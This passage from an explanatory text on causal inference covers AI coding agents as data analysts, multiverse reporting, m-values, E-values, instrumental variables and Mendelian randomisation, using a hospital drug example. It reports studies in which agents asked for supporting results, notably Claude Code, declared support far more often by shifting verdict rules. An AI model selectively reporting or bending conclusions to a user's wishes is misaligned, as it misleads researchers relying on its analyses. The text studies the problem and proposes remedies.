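Instructions can also change the conclusion while barely changing the numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration question to separate the choice of method from the verdict, the final judgement on whether the results support the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each under three sets of instructions.

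| Instructions | Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex runs supporting the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated anti-immigration belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Request to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

When asked for supporting results, Claude Code declared support in 90% of runs, up from 10% under neutral instructions. The average share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, and the confidence intervals for those shares overlapped. The request mostly changed how Claude Code got from estimates to a verdict. Under neutral instructions, 11 of the 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six outcomes had to show a significant negative effect. Only eight did so under the request for supporting results. Claude Code declared support in at least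 ten of the 12 remaining runs, compared with two of the nine neutral runs without such a rule. The same request hardly affected Codex, so a finding about one agent may not hold for another.

Alizadeh and colleagues found that the stated belief alone did not change either agent's average estimate, which conflicts with what Miao and colleagues found on the same question. Differences in design may explain the conflict. Miao and colleagues' agents had to try 100 analyses and report one, which gave them many chances to search and select. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, and they compared believers with neutral agents rather than with opponents. The two studies also used different models. If the design explains the conflict, a stated belief does the most harm when an agent tries many analyses and reports only one.

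Explicit pressure has the more consistent effect across studies. According to Miao and colleagues' summary of *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026), explicit prompting could lead agents to inflate their estimates, while ordinary or directional framing produced only modest shifts.

### Seeing the other analyses

Reviewing the finished report does not reliably expose selection. In the experiment with opposed beliefs, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reported analyses. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of these analyses, with three reviewers for each, and 31 (78%) passed by majority vote. The human reviewers saw about as much detail as a typical publication gives. They agreed with one another only weakly, so a pass is limited evidence that an analysis was sound. Even a reviewer who judged the reported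 analysis perfectly would not know which other analyses the agent had tried.

The write-up may also omit choices that the agent did make. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, use "silent decision" for a choice that appears in the code but not in the write-up. If the hospital's assistant dropped patients with missing blood pressure readings and didn't mention it, a reader could find out only by reading the code.

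In multiverse reporting, the analyst runs many defensible analyses and reports all the results, often as a specification curve, which orders the estimates from lowest to highest and shows the choices behind each one. Miao and colleagues built such a curve for the immigration question from 4,392 analyses that had passed review. About 71% gave negative estimates and the rest positive ones. How an analysis measured immigration mattered most. Using the number of immigrants already living in a country favoured negative results, while using the number arriving favoured positive ones. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

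They also propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have reported. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones, then

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}.

One human analysis of the immigration data reported an effect more than 12 standard errors below zero. Its m-value was 0.03, meaning that about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result at least as negative. If people reported typical analyses, 5% of reports would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% of 897 human results did. This pattern was stronger among the statistically significant results, and Miao and colleagues consider it consistent with substantial selective reporting.

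The m-value depends on which agents, personas and instructions produced the comparison set, although a second set built with Codex gave very similar rankings. A low m-value doesn't mean a result is wrong. Suppose the drug has no effect, as in world B, but the hospital did record frailty, in a field that only 10 of 1,000 agents noticed. Those ten would adjust for frailty and correctly report no effect, while the other 990 would report a reduction of about 5 points. The correct result would have an m-value of 2 × 10/1,000 = 0.02, and the wrong one would look typical.

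### When every analysis shares a false assumption

If the hospital had never recorded frailty, a thousand agents could vary the age bands, exclusions and statistical model, and all find that the drug reduces mortality by about 5 points. Their agreement would show that the estimate does not depend on those choices, but not whether doctors withheld the drug from frail patients, because every analysis assumes that they did not.

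A short formula separates the problems. Let θ be the true effect, D the sample of data, M the chosen analysis and b the resulting estimate. The average squared error of the estimate is

E[(b − θ)²] = (E[b] − θ)² + E_M[Var_D(b | M)] + Var_M(E_D[b | M]).

The first term is the squared distance between the average estimate and the truth, and the error from a false identification assumption appears in this term. The second is sampling error, and the third is variation between analyses, which a multiverse is meant to reveal. Miao and colleagues divide the variance of an estimate into these last two terms. In world B, the estimates centre on −5 and the truth is 0, so the first term is 25 squared percentage points. Sampling error contributes about 2, and if the agents agree, variation between analyses contributes almost nothing. Running more agents would give a more precise measure of the last term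 but would not change the first.

Agents that share training data may well share assumptions. Bertran and colleagues list "shared blind spots" among the limits of their method, and the trading study contains an example. Two of its six questions require the analyst to infer whether a buyer or a seller started each trade. The usual method is known to perform poorly for a fund that trades as fast as SPY, yet none of the 150 agents checked its accuracy. All 150 also estimated change by fitting a linear time trend, although the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this.

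Disagreement between analyses can sometimes reveal an identification problem if the analyses rest on different assumptions. If some of the hospital's agents adjusted for measured characteristics and others used doctors' prescribing habits as an instrument, a large gap between their answers would suggest that at least one approach had failed, or that they were estimating effects in different patients. Counting the agents on each side would not show which explanation was right. In the immigration analyses, pooling countries and comparing each country with itself over time also rely on different assumptions about confounding. A specification curve that mixes such results should label them by assumption, so that a reader who doubts one assumption can set aside the estimates that need it.

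### What to disclose

Bertran and colleagues argue that AI-generated analyses should come with multiverse reporting and the exact prompts, which should be treated like code and data. For a causal estimate, this means giving the reader the full instructions, including any persona or stated expectation, along with every analysis the assistant tried and the spread of results. The experiments on verdicts suggest also reporting the rule for what counts as support, which the assistant should write down before it sees any results. The report should also name the model and its version. Gao and Xiao warn that this is necessary but not sufficient for reproducing a result, because the same model makes different choices from run to run.

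Cost is no longer much of a reason to avoid running many analyses. The 4,392 analyses of the immigration question cost about $100, and the same set can be compared with every published claim on that question. Specifying the design more fully can narrow the spread of estimates. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason, the estimates clustered around the team's original result.

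Disclosure is hard to enforce because, even if an agent logs everything it does in a session, a user can run several sessions and submit only the log of the one with the best answer. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, address a related problem in research that uses models to generate or label data, where a researcher can adjust the prompt until the desired result appears. They propose registering the study in advance for a future model, since nobody can yet have tuned prompts on it. Someone also has to decide which analyses are reasonable enough to include in the spread, and Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that any such standard is a choice.

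The assistant has to state separately that every analysis assumes treated and untreated patients were equally frail. The hospital would not learn this even from a full and honest disclosure of the instructions, the analyses and how much their results varied.

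## Stating unconfoundedness and what was not measured

Unmeasured confounding threatens most observational studies, but many researchers do not discuss it. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, collected 87 papers that reported an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result. For comparison, they sampled papers from the same journals without E-values. In a reply, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, point out that 52 of the 69 comparison papers apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding. Even among the 87, only 34 named a specific variable that the analysis had missed. A language model that learns to write up studies from the published literature therefore has few good examples to follow.

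### What a useful statement contains

In a useful statement, the assistant lists the variables it adjusted for and gives a reason for each. It also names the most plausible missing confounder and says which way that confounder would bias the result and how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. The hospital learns nothing about this study from "other factors may explain the association", because that is true of every observational study.

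Suppose the hospital recorded age, sex and blood pressure on arrival, and adjusting for all three leaves the risk ratio at 0.67 because their small imbalances offset one another. The assistant could write:

> This estimate adjusts for age, sex and blood pressure on arrival, because each affects survival and may have influenced who got the drug. The records do not show frailty. If doctors withheld the drug from frail patients, the estimate makes the drug look better than it is. Frailty twice as common among untreated patients could account for the whole difference only if it at least tripled the risk of death.

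A doctor who works on the ward can dispute any of these sentences. The doctor may know that frailty did not influence prescribing, or that something else did.

The direction of the bias depends on how the missing variable relates to both treatment and outcome. In world B, leaving out frailty makes the drug look better than it is, because doctors tended to withhold it from frail patients. If doctors had instead saved the drug for the sickest patients, the true effect would be larger than the estimated 5 points, and the missing variable would give readers little reason to doubt that the drug works.

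Language models sometimes give only a vague caveat, even when pressed to be specific. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) gave five models 1,000 short scenarios, each with a causal trap such as confounding, and had another model criticise their answers. In 51 scenarios, all five models failed to recover from their initial errors. Chang and Geng attributed 17 of these failures to confounding. The models wrote that "other factors" might explain the association but did not name the confounder, which was seasonal workload in one scenario and market conditions in another. In some of these cases, they had judged the causal claim correctly. The 51 scenarios were the hardest, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the finding does not show how often current assistants do the same.

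Models do better when someone asks them to name unmeasured confounders. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro summaries of four published studies and asked each to name three unmeasured confounders per study. They judged all four models' suggestions reasonable. For smoking and pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs), every model named genetic susceptibility and workplace exposures such as dust.

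A plausible list of unmeasured confounders can still miss the most important one. One of the four studies compared survival among Alzheimer's patients on different treatments. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini listed disease severity, which could affect both the prescription and survival, much as frailty does in the hospital example. ChatGPT left out severity and listed diet, sleep and stress. Gemini also listed adherence to treatment, which comes after the prescription and so cannot have influenced it. It may work better to ask the model what the doctors knew about each patient that the records omit.

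### Causal diagrams

Whether an analyst should adjust for a variable depends on what causes it and what it causes. In a causal diagram, the analyst draws each variable as a point and each direct effect as an arrow. A missing arrow is also a claim, because it means that one variable has no direct effect on another. The diagram for world B has two arrows:

drug ← frailty → death

The drug and death are associated along this path, although no arrow leads from one to the other. Analysts call it a backdoor path because it begins with an arrow into the treatment. Adjusting for frailty closes it. Unconfoundedness holds if the adjustment variables close every backdoor path and include nothing that the treatment affects, so naming a missing confounder means identifying a path that is still open.

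Some adjustments do harm. A mediator is a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome:

drug → complication → death

Adjusting for the complication hides whatever benefit comes from preventing it, which in the earlier hospital example was the drug's whole benefit.

A collider is a variable that two others both affect:

drug → intensive care ← frailty

Suppose neither the drug nor intensive care affects survival. 30% of patients are frail, and doctors gave the drug at random, so this share is the same among treated and untreated patients. Patients go to intensive care if they are frail or if they get the drug, which requires monitoring. An analyst who looks only at intensive care patients compares all the treated patients, of whom 12.5% die, with the frail untreated ones, of whom 30% die. The drug therefore appears to save 17.5 patients in 100. The full dataset had no confounding,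 and the analyst created the bias by restricting it.

Adjusting for every available column is therefore risky. The assistant should tell the reader when the hospital recorded each variable, because anything recorded after treatment may be a mediator or a collider. Even a variable recorded before treatment can be a collider if it shares one hidden cause with the treatment and another with the outcome.

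Drawing a causal diagram first may help a model reason. In one version of Chang and Geng's test, the critic named the type of trap, and each model had to write out a causal diagram before answering again. Accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points from 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and by 8.0 points from 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but fell by 2.2 points for GPT-4o. The diagram may not explain all of the gains, because the models were also told the type of trap.

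A model can also draw the wrong diagram. In one scenario, GPT-4o wrote that it had made a mistake about a mediator, then relabelled the mediator as a confounder. The critic was also unreliable, with 45% of its collider diagnoses correct, compared with 86% of its confounding diagnoses. If the assistant includes the diagram in its report, a reader who knows the subject can at least spot a wrong arrow.

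### Negative controls

Some falsification tests can reveal a missing confounder without measuring it. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* describes one, the negative control, which uses an exposure and an outcome that, as far as anyone knows, have no causal relationship. If the analysis finds an effect anyway, the analysis is biased.

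The hospital could use falls in the year before admission, which the drug cannot have prevented. Suppose 40% of frail patients and 5% of robust patients had fallen. In world B, 12% of treated and 19% of untreated patients would then have a fall on record. The same analysis that suggests the drug saves lives would also suggest that it prevented these earlier falls, with an apparent effect of −7 points (95% interval from about −10 to −4).

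This result would show that the groups differed before treatment, but not how much that difference distorts the estimate for deaths. The assistant could adjust for falls as a proxy for frailty, but they are a poor one. In this example, the adjusted estimate would still show an apparent benefit of 4.1 points, when the true effect is zero.

A negative control can reveal only confounders that affect the control outcome, so a hidden variable that raises the risk of death but not of falling would go unnoticed. The assistant should report which control outcome it used, why the drug could not affect that outcome, and which confounders the control could have detected.

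A narrow confidence interval is no substitute for such a test. In *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a system in which language-model agents propose confounders, such as hypertension and diabetes, for experts to review. They tried it on Taiwanese patients with acute coronary syndrome. Lee and colleagues took narrower intervals as a sign of less bias and considered confounding adequately controlled in patients with narrow intervals. For one treatment, the average width fell from 0.260 to 0.133 over three rounds. But width measures precision, and a precise estimate can still be wrong, as in world B.

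### Deriving the E-value

To say how strong a missing confounder would have to be, an analyst needs to know how much bias a confounder of a given strength can produce. Suppose the drug does nothing, and a fraction p of treated patients have some hidden characteristic. It is a times as common among the untreated, and it multiplies the risk of death by b. The risk of death among the untreated, divided by the risk among the treated, is then

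[1 + (b − 1)ap] / [1 + (b − 1)p].

This ratio grows with p. But ap is a share of patients and cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is largest when p = 1/a, where it equals

B = ab / (a + b − 1).

In *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, Ding and VanderWeele (2015) call B the bounding factor. They prove that the same limit applies to any number and kind of hidden confounders, whether or not the treatment works, if a and b are the largest ratios between any categories of the confounders. For a drug that appears protective, the true risk ratio is at most the observed one multiplied by B. The hospital observed 0.67, or 1/1.5, so confounding can explain away the whole result only if B is at least 1.5.

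The E-value is the strength needed when a and b are equal. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed that every observational study of causes report it or use some other sensitivity analysis. Let R be the observed risk ratio, or its inverse if the ratio is below 1. Setting a = b = E and B = R gives E² = R(2E − 1), and so

E = R + √(R(R − 1)).

For the hospital, R = 1.5 and E = 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.37. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend an E-value for the confidence limit closest to no effect. The hospital's risk ratio has a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.85. The inverse of 0.85 is 1.18, which gives an E-value of 1.65. A confounder with associations of 1.65 could therefore be enough to shift the interval to include no effect.

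For frailty in world B, a is 2 and b is 6, so its bounding factor is 2 × 6/(2 + 6 − 1) = 1.71. This exceeds 1.5, so frailty is strong enough to explain the result, even though a is below the E-value of 2.37. The E-value is a threshold for both associations only when they are equal. When they differ, a stronger association on one side can make up for a weaker one on the other.

| How many times as common among the untreated | Increase in risk of death needed to explain the estimate | Increase needed for the interval to reach no effect |
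|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No increase is enough | 1.87 times |
| 2 | 3.00 times | 1.45 times |
| 3 | 2.00 times | 1.30 times |
| 6 | 1.67 times | 1.23 times |

Confounders that meet these thresholds can explain the result but do not always. Frailty's bounding factor is 1.71, but with 20% of the treated and 40% of the untreated frail, the actual distortion is 1.5. If the shares were 2% and 4%, the two associations would still be 2 and 6, but the distortion would be only 1.09. VanderWeele and Ding note that a rare confounder biases an estimate less.

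An assistant can also get the E-value wrong by starting from an odds ratio, which many regression programs report. VanderWeele and Ding advise using the odds ratio directly when fewer than about 15% of people have the outcome, and its square root when more do. The hospital's outcome rate is close to 15%. Using the odds ratio directly gives an E-value of 2.55, and using its square root gives 1.83. An assistant that has the counts should calculate the risk ratio, which avoids having to choose between the two.

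### The robustness value and benchmarks

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett devised a similar measure for linear regression, the robustness value. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* presents it alongside the E-value as one of two common statistics for this purpose. It expresses a confounder's strength as a share of variation explained. Let R_D be the share of the variation in treatment that the confounder explains, after adjustment for the measured variables. Let R_Y be the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains, after adjustment for those variables and the treatment. A confounder that pushes the estimate away from zero accounts for all of it when

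R_Y × R_D / (1 − R_D) = t² / df,

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is the number of degrees of freedom, roughly the sample size. For the hospital's unadjusted comparison, t is 3.39 and df is 1,998, so the right-hand side is 0.00575. The robustness value is the solution when R_Y and R_D are equal, which here is about 7.3%. A confounder that explained 7.3% of the variation in both treatment and death could reduce the estimate to zero, and 3.1% would be enough for the interval to include zero.

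Frailty in world B explains 4.8% of the variation in treatment and 11.5% of the remaining variation in deaths. The first figure is below 7.3% and the second is above it, but together they satisfy the equation exactly. As with the E-value, a reader has to consider both associations.

Few readers can judge whether 2.37 or 7.3% is large. VanderWeele and Ding write that twofold or threefold effects are not particularly common in biomedical and social research, and that variables with effects this large on both treatment and outcome are probably rarer still. VanderWeele and Mathur suggest comparing the E-value with the associations found for the study's own measured variables, or with those found in earlier studies that measured the missing one.

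Suppose patients over 75 at the hospital died three times as often as younger ones, no other measured variable was more strongly associated with death, and none was more than 1.2 times as common in one treatment group as in the other. The bounding factor for a hidden confounder of that strength is 3 × 1.2/(3 + 1.2 − 1) = 1.125. It could raise the risk ratio from 0.67 to 0.75 at most, too little to overturn the result. Frailty could have a larger effect, because in world B doctors considered it when they decided whom to treat. A measured variable is a good benchmark only if it influenced those decisions about as much as the missing one did. For frailty, the assistant would do better to look for studies of similar patients that recorded it.

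### Objections to the E-value

The critics' main complaint is that people can calculate an E-value without thinking about confounding. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum warn in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (2019) that automating the calculation may give researchers an excuse to skip that thinking. Sjölander and Greenland write in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (2022) that critics agree the E-value merely transforms the observed risk ratio. Two hospitals with a risk ratio of 0.67 would both get an E-value of 2.37, even if one had adjusted for 50 well-chosen variables and the other for none.

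Some published papers use E-values mechanically. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis*, a study of cannabis and cancer rates, expands the term as "expected values" and cites 1.25 as the usual threshold for a potentially causal effect. A risk ratio of only 1.04 gives an E-value of about 1.25. VanderWeele and Ding deliberately proposed no cut-off.

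Papers also draw different conclusions from similar E-values. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index*, a study of preeclampsia, reports E-values of 1.73 for the estimate and 1.46 for the interval, and concludes that the association is "moderately robust". *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* reports 1.63 and 1.16, and cautions against treating the E-value as evidence of causality. The second study's E-value for the interval is lower, but its caution applies equally to the first study.

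Sjölander and Greenland add a statistical objection, based on Swedish records of 288,253 cancer patients. They studied whether common anti-inflammatory drugs were associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. They treated the 14 recorded confounders as a complete set, which let them calculate the exact bias from leaving some out. Omitting all 14 gave a risk ratio of 1.24 instead of 1.15, a bias of 7%. The E-value was 1.79, but the omitted variables had associations of 9.93 with treatment and 261 with the outcome, because the definitions of these associations compare the most extreme combinations of all 14. Even an analyst who knew both figures could conclude only that the true risk ratio was at least 0.13.

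A high E-value may therefore falsely reassure readers, because many modest confounders can together have associations far above it, while a low one may alarm them needlessly, because the actual bias can be much smaller than the maximum. Sjölander and Greenland also recount the objection that adjusting for strong confounders such as age may already remove much of the bias from unmeasured ones. If age and blood pressure captured part of frailty at the hospital, frailty's remaining associations would be smaller than 2 and 6.

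VanderWeele and Mathur accept that people can misuse the E-value and that it depends on context. They want authors to report it for both the estimate and the interval, discuss specific missing confounders, and compare it with known associations. They consider it most helpful when there is one known unmeasured confounder, or when the study has adjusted for all the known ones. If three or four important confounders are missing, they think the data are probably unsuitable for the question. They also suspect that researchers report E-values mainly when they are large, and want journals to require some sensitivity analysis in every observational study, which an assistant could run by default.

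This reply answers the charge of mechanical use only if authors go beyond the calculation, which takes a second, and use their knowledge of the subject to judge whether a strong enough confounder exists. *Applying two approaches to detect unmeasured confounding due to time-varying variables*, a study of COVID-19 vaccines and myocarditis, does both. In one scenario, a confounder could explain away a threefold increase in risk only if its association with myocarditis exceeded 7, and the study then considers whether such a confounder is realistic. Analysts can also use probabilistic bias analysis, which assigns probabilities to a range of confounder strengths. All of these methods require analysts to decide first which violations to examine, and *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* notes that there is little guidance on how to do so.

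### Can language models make the judgement?

Xiang and colleagues tested models on 11 E-values, ranging from 1.32 to 4.25, from four published studies. The models had to calculate each E-value without being given the formula, then judge whether unmeasured confounding could explain the association away, answering "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely".

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini got all 11 values right. DeepSeek's values were off by up to 0.23, and it answered "possibly" every time, whatever the value, which is as uninformative as "other factors may exist".

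The other three models' verdicts broadly followed the E-value. All three answered "unlikely" at 4.25, and they mostly answered "possibly" for mid-range values. They sometimes disagreed. At 1.32, for weight loss and back pain, Claude answered "highly likely" while ChatGPT and Gemini answered "possibly". At 3.69, for smoking and pulmonary fibrosis, Gemini answered "possibly" while ChatGPT and Claude answered "unlikely".

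Xiang and colleagues count this pattern in the models' favour, but a simple rule that converted large E-values to "unlikely" and small ones to "highly likely" would do about as well. The critics ask whether a real confounder has the required strength. Xiang and colleagues did tell the models to consider whether such a confounder was plausible, but they asked for specific confounders only after the verdict, and never asked how strong those confounders were or in which direction they would bias the result. An assistant should first name the confounder, then estimate its associations with treatment and outcome from other studies, and then calculate whether it could explain the result.

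## Stating the exclusion restriction and parallel trends

Researchers can use an instrument or difference-in-differences to estimate an effect without measuring every confounder, but instead of unconfoundedness, these designs require other assumptions that data cannot confirm. The main ones are the exclusion restriction for an instrument and parallel trends for difference-in-differences. If an assistant uses one of these designs and warns only that treated and untreated patients may differ, its reader will check the wrong assumption.

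### Estimating an effect with an instrument

Suppose half of the 2,000 patients in the hospital example attended hospitals that favour the drug, and the other half attended hospitals that use it sparingly.

| | Patients | Treated | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring hospitals | 1,000 | 70% | 115 | 11.5% |
| Sparing hospitals | 1,000 | 30% | 135 | 13.5% |

The totals are still 1,000 treated patients and 250 deaths, but the analyst now compares the two kinds of hospital instead of treated and untreated patients. Favouring hospitals treat 40 more patients in every 100 and lose 2 fewer. If the drug is the only reason for the lower death rate, those 40 extra treatments prevent 2 deaths, so the effect is

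(11.5 − 13.5) / (0.70 − 0.30) = −2 / 0.4 = −5 percentage points.

This comparison can help distinguish world A from world B, which the original table could not do. In world A, where the drug saves 5 patients in 100, the expected death rates at the two kinds of hospital are 11.5% and 13.5%. In world B, where the drug does nothing, both kinds would lose about 12.5% of their patients, provided they admitted similar people.

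Dividing by 0.4 multiplies the sampling error by 2.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −12 to +2 points, compared with −7.9 to −2.1 for the simple comparison. With the same percentages, each group would need more than about 2,100 patients for the interval to exclude zero.

### What the instrument has to satisfy

Walker, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*, define an instrument by three assumptions: relevance, independence and the exclusion restriction. Obtaining a single estimate requires a fourth assumption, often monotonicity.

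*Relevance* means that the instrument is associated with treatment. Analysts can verify this with data, and they usually report an F-statistic, which measures the strength of the association. *An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation* gives the rule of thumb that an instrument is weak if the F-statistic is below 10. For the hospitals, the F-statistic is about 380, which shows only that they prescribe differently.

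*Independence* means that the instrument and the outcome have no uncontrolled common cause. Here, the two kinds of hospital must admit patients with similar chances of survival. If the drug does nothing, but 26% of patients at favouring hospitals and 34% at sparing hospitals are frail, the death rates will be 11.5% and 13.5%. A frailty gap of only 8 points is enough to produce the whole estimate, whereas it took a 20-point gap in the comparison of treated and untreated patients.

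An assistant can compare the ages and blood pressures of patients at the two kinds of hospital. A large imbalance would suggest that unrecorded characteristics differ too. But balance on measured variables does not establish balance on unmeasured ones, as Labrecque and Swanson (2018) point out in *Understanding the Assumptions Underlying Instrumental Variable Analyses*.

The *exclusion restriction* means that the hospital's preference affects survival only through the drug. Walker and colleagues warn that a doctor's prescribing preference may go along with "broader differences in care". A doctor who favours a certain chemotherapy may also prescribe anti-nausea medicine with it, which would distort a study of side effects. Hospitals that favour the drug might also have more nurses or start other treatments sooner.

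*Monotonicity* means that no patient would get the drug at a sparing hospital but not at a favouring one. If it holds, about 30% of patients would get the drug at either kind of hospital, 30% would get it at neither, and 40%, called compliers, would get it only at a favouring hospital. If the other three assumptions also hold, the choice of hospital does not change the death rate of the other 60%, so the whole 2-point difference comes from the compliers. The −5 points is therefore the drug's average effect on compliers and may not apply to anyone else.

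Monotonicity would fail if sparing hospitals reserved the drug for very frail patients while favouring hospitals gave it to everyone except them. Suppose 45% of patients would get the drug only at a favouring hospital, and it lowers their risk of death by 5 points. Another 5% would get it only at a sparing hospital, and it lowers their risk by 20 points. The death rates would then differ by 0.45 × 5 − 0.05 × 20 = 1.25 points. Dividing by the difference in drug use, 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, gives an estimate of −3.1 points, a smaller reduction than in either group.

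Researchers can look for such patients by asking doctors how they would treat the same hypothetical cases. According to Walker and colleagues, these surveys suggest that strict monotonicity is unlikely to hold for doctors' preferences, because treatment decisions vary so much. An analyst could instead assume that the drug has the same effect on everyone, in which case the estimate would apply to all patients. That is hard to believe when the outcome is death, because an identical effect on every patient would mean that the drug either made no difference or completely determined who died.

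The assistant cannot tell which patients are compliers, because it sees each patient at only one hospital. It can estimate how many there are and describe their measured characteristics, but both are harder when the instrument is only a stand-in for the doctor's preference. *Triangulating Instrumental Variable, confounder adjustment and difference-in-difference methods for comparative effectiveness research*, a study of two classes of diabetes drug, uses each provider's most recent prescription as a stand-in for its preference.

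### The cost of a small violation

Suppose better care at the favouring hospitals saves 1 patient in 100, whether or not the patient gets the drug. Only 1 of the 2 points is then due to the drug, and its estimated effect halves to −1/0.4 = −2.5 points. In general, if the hospital's direct effect on the risk of death is γ points, the drug's effect is

β = (−2 − γ) / 0.4.

The exclusion restriction is the claim that γ = 0.

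| Direct effect of a favouring hospital | Drug's effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 life in 100 | −7.5 | −14.7 to −0.3 |
| None | −5.0 | −12.2 to 2.2 |
| Saves 1 in 100 | −2.5 | −9.7 to 4.7 |
| Saves 2 in 100 | 0 | −7.2 to 7.2 |

Weaker instruments magnify the error. If the two kinds of hospital had treated 55% and 45% of their patients, the divisor would be 0.1, and a direct effect of 1 point would move the estimate by 10 points.

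In *Plausibly Exogenous*, Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012) turned this reasoning into a general method for instruments that may not be perfectly valid. In one version, the analyst chooses a range for γ, calculates an interval for each value in the range, and reports an interval that covers them all. If favouring hospitals save between 0 and 1 patient in 100 by other means, the combined interval runs from −12.2 to 4.7.

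Another version assigns probabilities to the values of γ. If the analyst's best guess is that better care saves 0.5 patients per 100, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate becomes −3.75, with an interval from about −11.4 to 3.9. This interval is narrower because it gives less weight to extreme values, but the assistant has to justify the probabilities. The 2026 paper *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* shows how to relax exclusion or independence without assuming monotonicity, and gives a range of effects.

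Data can sometimes help the assistant choose γ. In *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018) estimate it in a group whose treatment the instrument does not change. In the hospital example, patients allergic to the drug would not get it at any hospital. If their death rate was also 1 point lower at hospitals that favour the drug, the drug could not be the reason, and the assistant could use γ = −1 for everyone else. This assumes that better care helps allergic patients as much as it helps others. There may also be so few allergic patients that the estimate is very imprecise.

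Before choosing a range, the assistant needs to know how the instrument might affect the outcome through routes other than the treatment. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026), which describes language-model agents that propose and criticise instruments, gives the example of rainfall, which researchers used as an instrument to study how war affects a country's progress. Later work cast doubt on this choice because rainfall may affect progress directly. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon searched existing social science for such routes and found 194 potential violations for studies that use weather as an instrument. An assistant could run a similar search for any proposed instrument and list the most plausible routes in its report.

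### What tests of an instrument can refute

Pearl's instrumental inequalities, a test for bad instruments, cannot rule out this instrument. As with the two kinds of doctor, the patients divide too evenly for the instrument to fail the test.

With more than one instrument, an analyst can run an overidentification test, which checks whether the instruments give compatible estimates. Suppose the assistant also used the distance from each patient's home to the nearest hospital that favours the drug. If distance gave an estimate of +3, hospital preference gave −5, and chance could not explain the gap, at least one assumption would be false. As Labrecque and Swanson note, the test cannot identify which instrument is faulty or which assumption it violates. Both instruments could be valid if they changed the treatment of different patients and the drug affected those patients differently.

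Agreement between the two estimates would be weak support for the exclusion restriction. Patients who live near a hospital that favours the treatment are more likely to be treated there, so better care at that hospital could bias both estimates in the same direction, making them similar but wrong.

The most common use of instruments in medicine is Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants that people inherit largely by chance. To study whether LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, for example, researchers compare people with and without variants that raise it. The exclusion restriction fails if a variant also affects heart disease other than through LDL cholesterol, a problem called horizontal pleiotropy. Vertical pleiotropy, where a variant affects several traits along the same causal pathway, does not violate the restriction. *Methodological challenges, solution pathways, and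 future priorities in Mendelian randomization research* examined 307 papers on problems with the method and found that horizontal pleiotropy was the main subject of 90, more than any other problem.

*Falsification of the instrumental variable conditions in Mendelian randomization studies* (Guo, Diemer and colleagues, 2023) applied the instrumental inequalities to genetic variants from earlier studies, using data on more than 420,000 people in the UK Biobank. The researchers examined six possible causes of coronary artery disease, including LDL cholesterol, vitamin D and alcohol. All 1,077 variants passed when tested one at a time, and the largest sum was 0.51, below the limit of 1. When the researchers combined the variants for each cause into a single score, five of the six scores failed. The sum for the LDL cholesterol score was 1.50.

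So the passes for single variants were weak evidence that those variants were valid. Guo and colleagues stress that all of the variants might be invalid despite passing. The failures are also hard to interpret. They could come from pleiotropy, from the way people entered the study, or from the test itself, which required the researchers to divide continuous measures such as cholesterol into ten groups.

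Another common test, MR-Egger, checks whether the variants' direct effects average out to zero. It found no significant problem for LDL cholesterol or alcohol, although both scores had failed the inequalities. MR-Egger relies on extra assumptions, including that a variant's direct effect is unrelated to how strongly the variant affects the supposed cause. An assistant that ran several tests and reported only the passes would mislead its reader.

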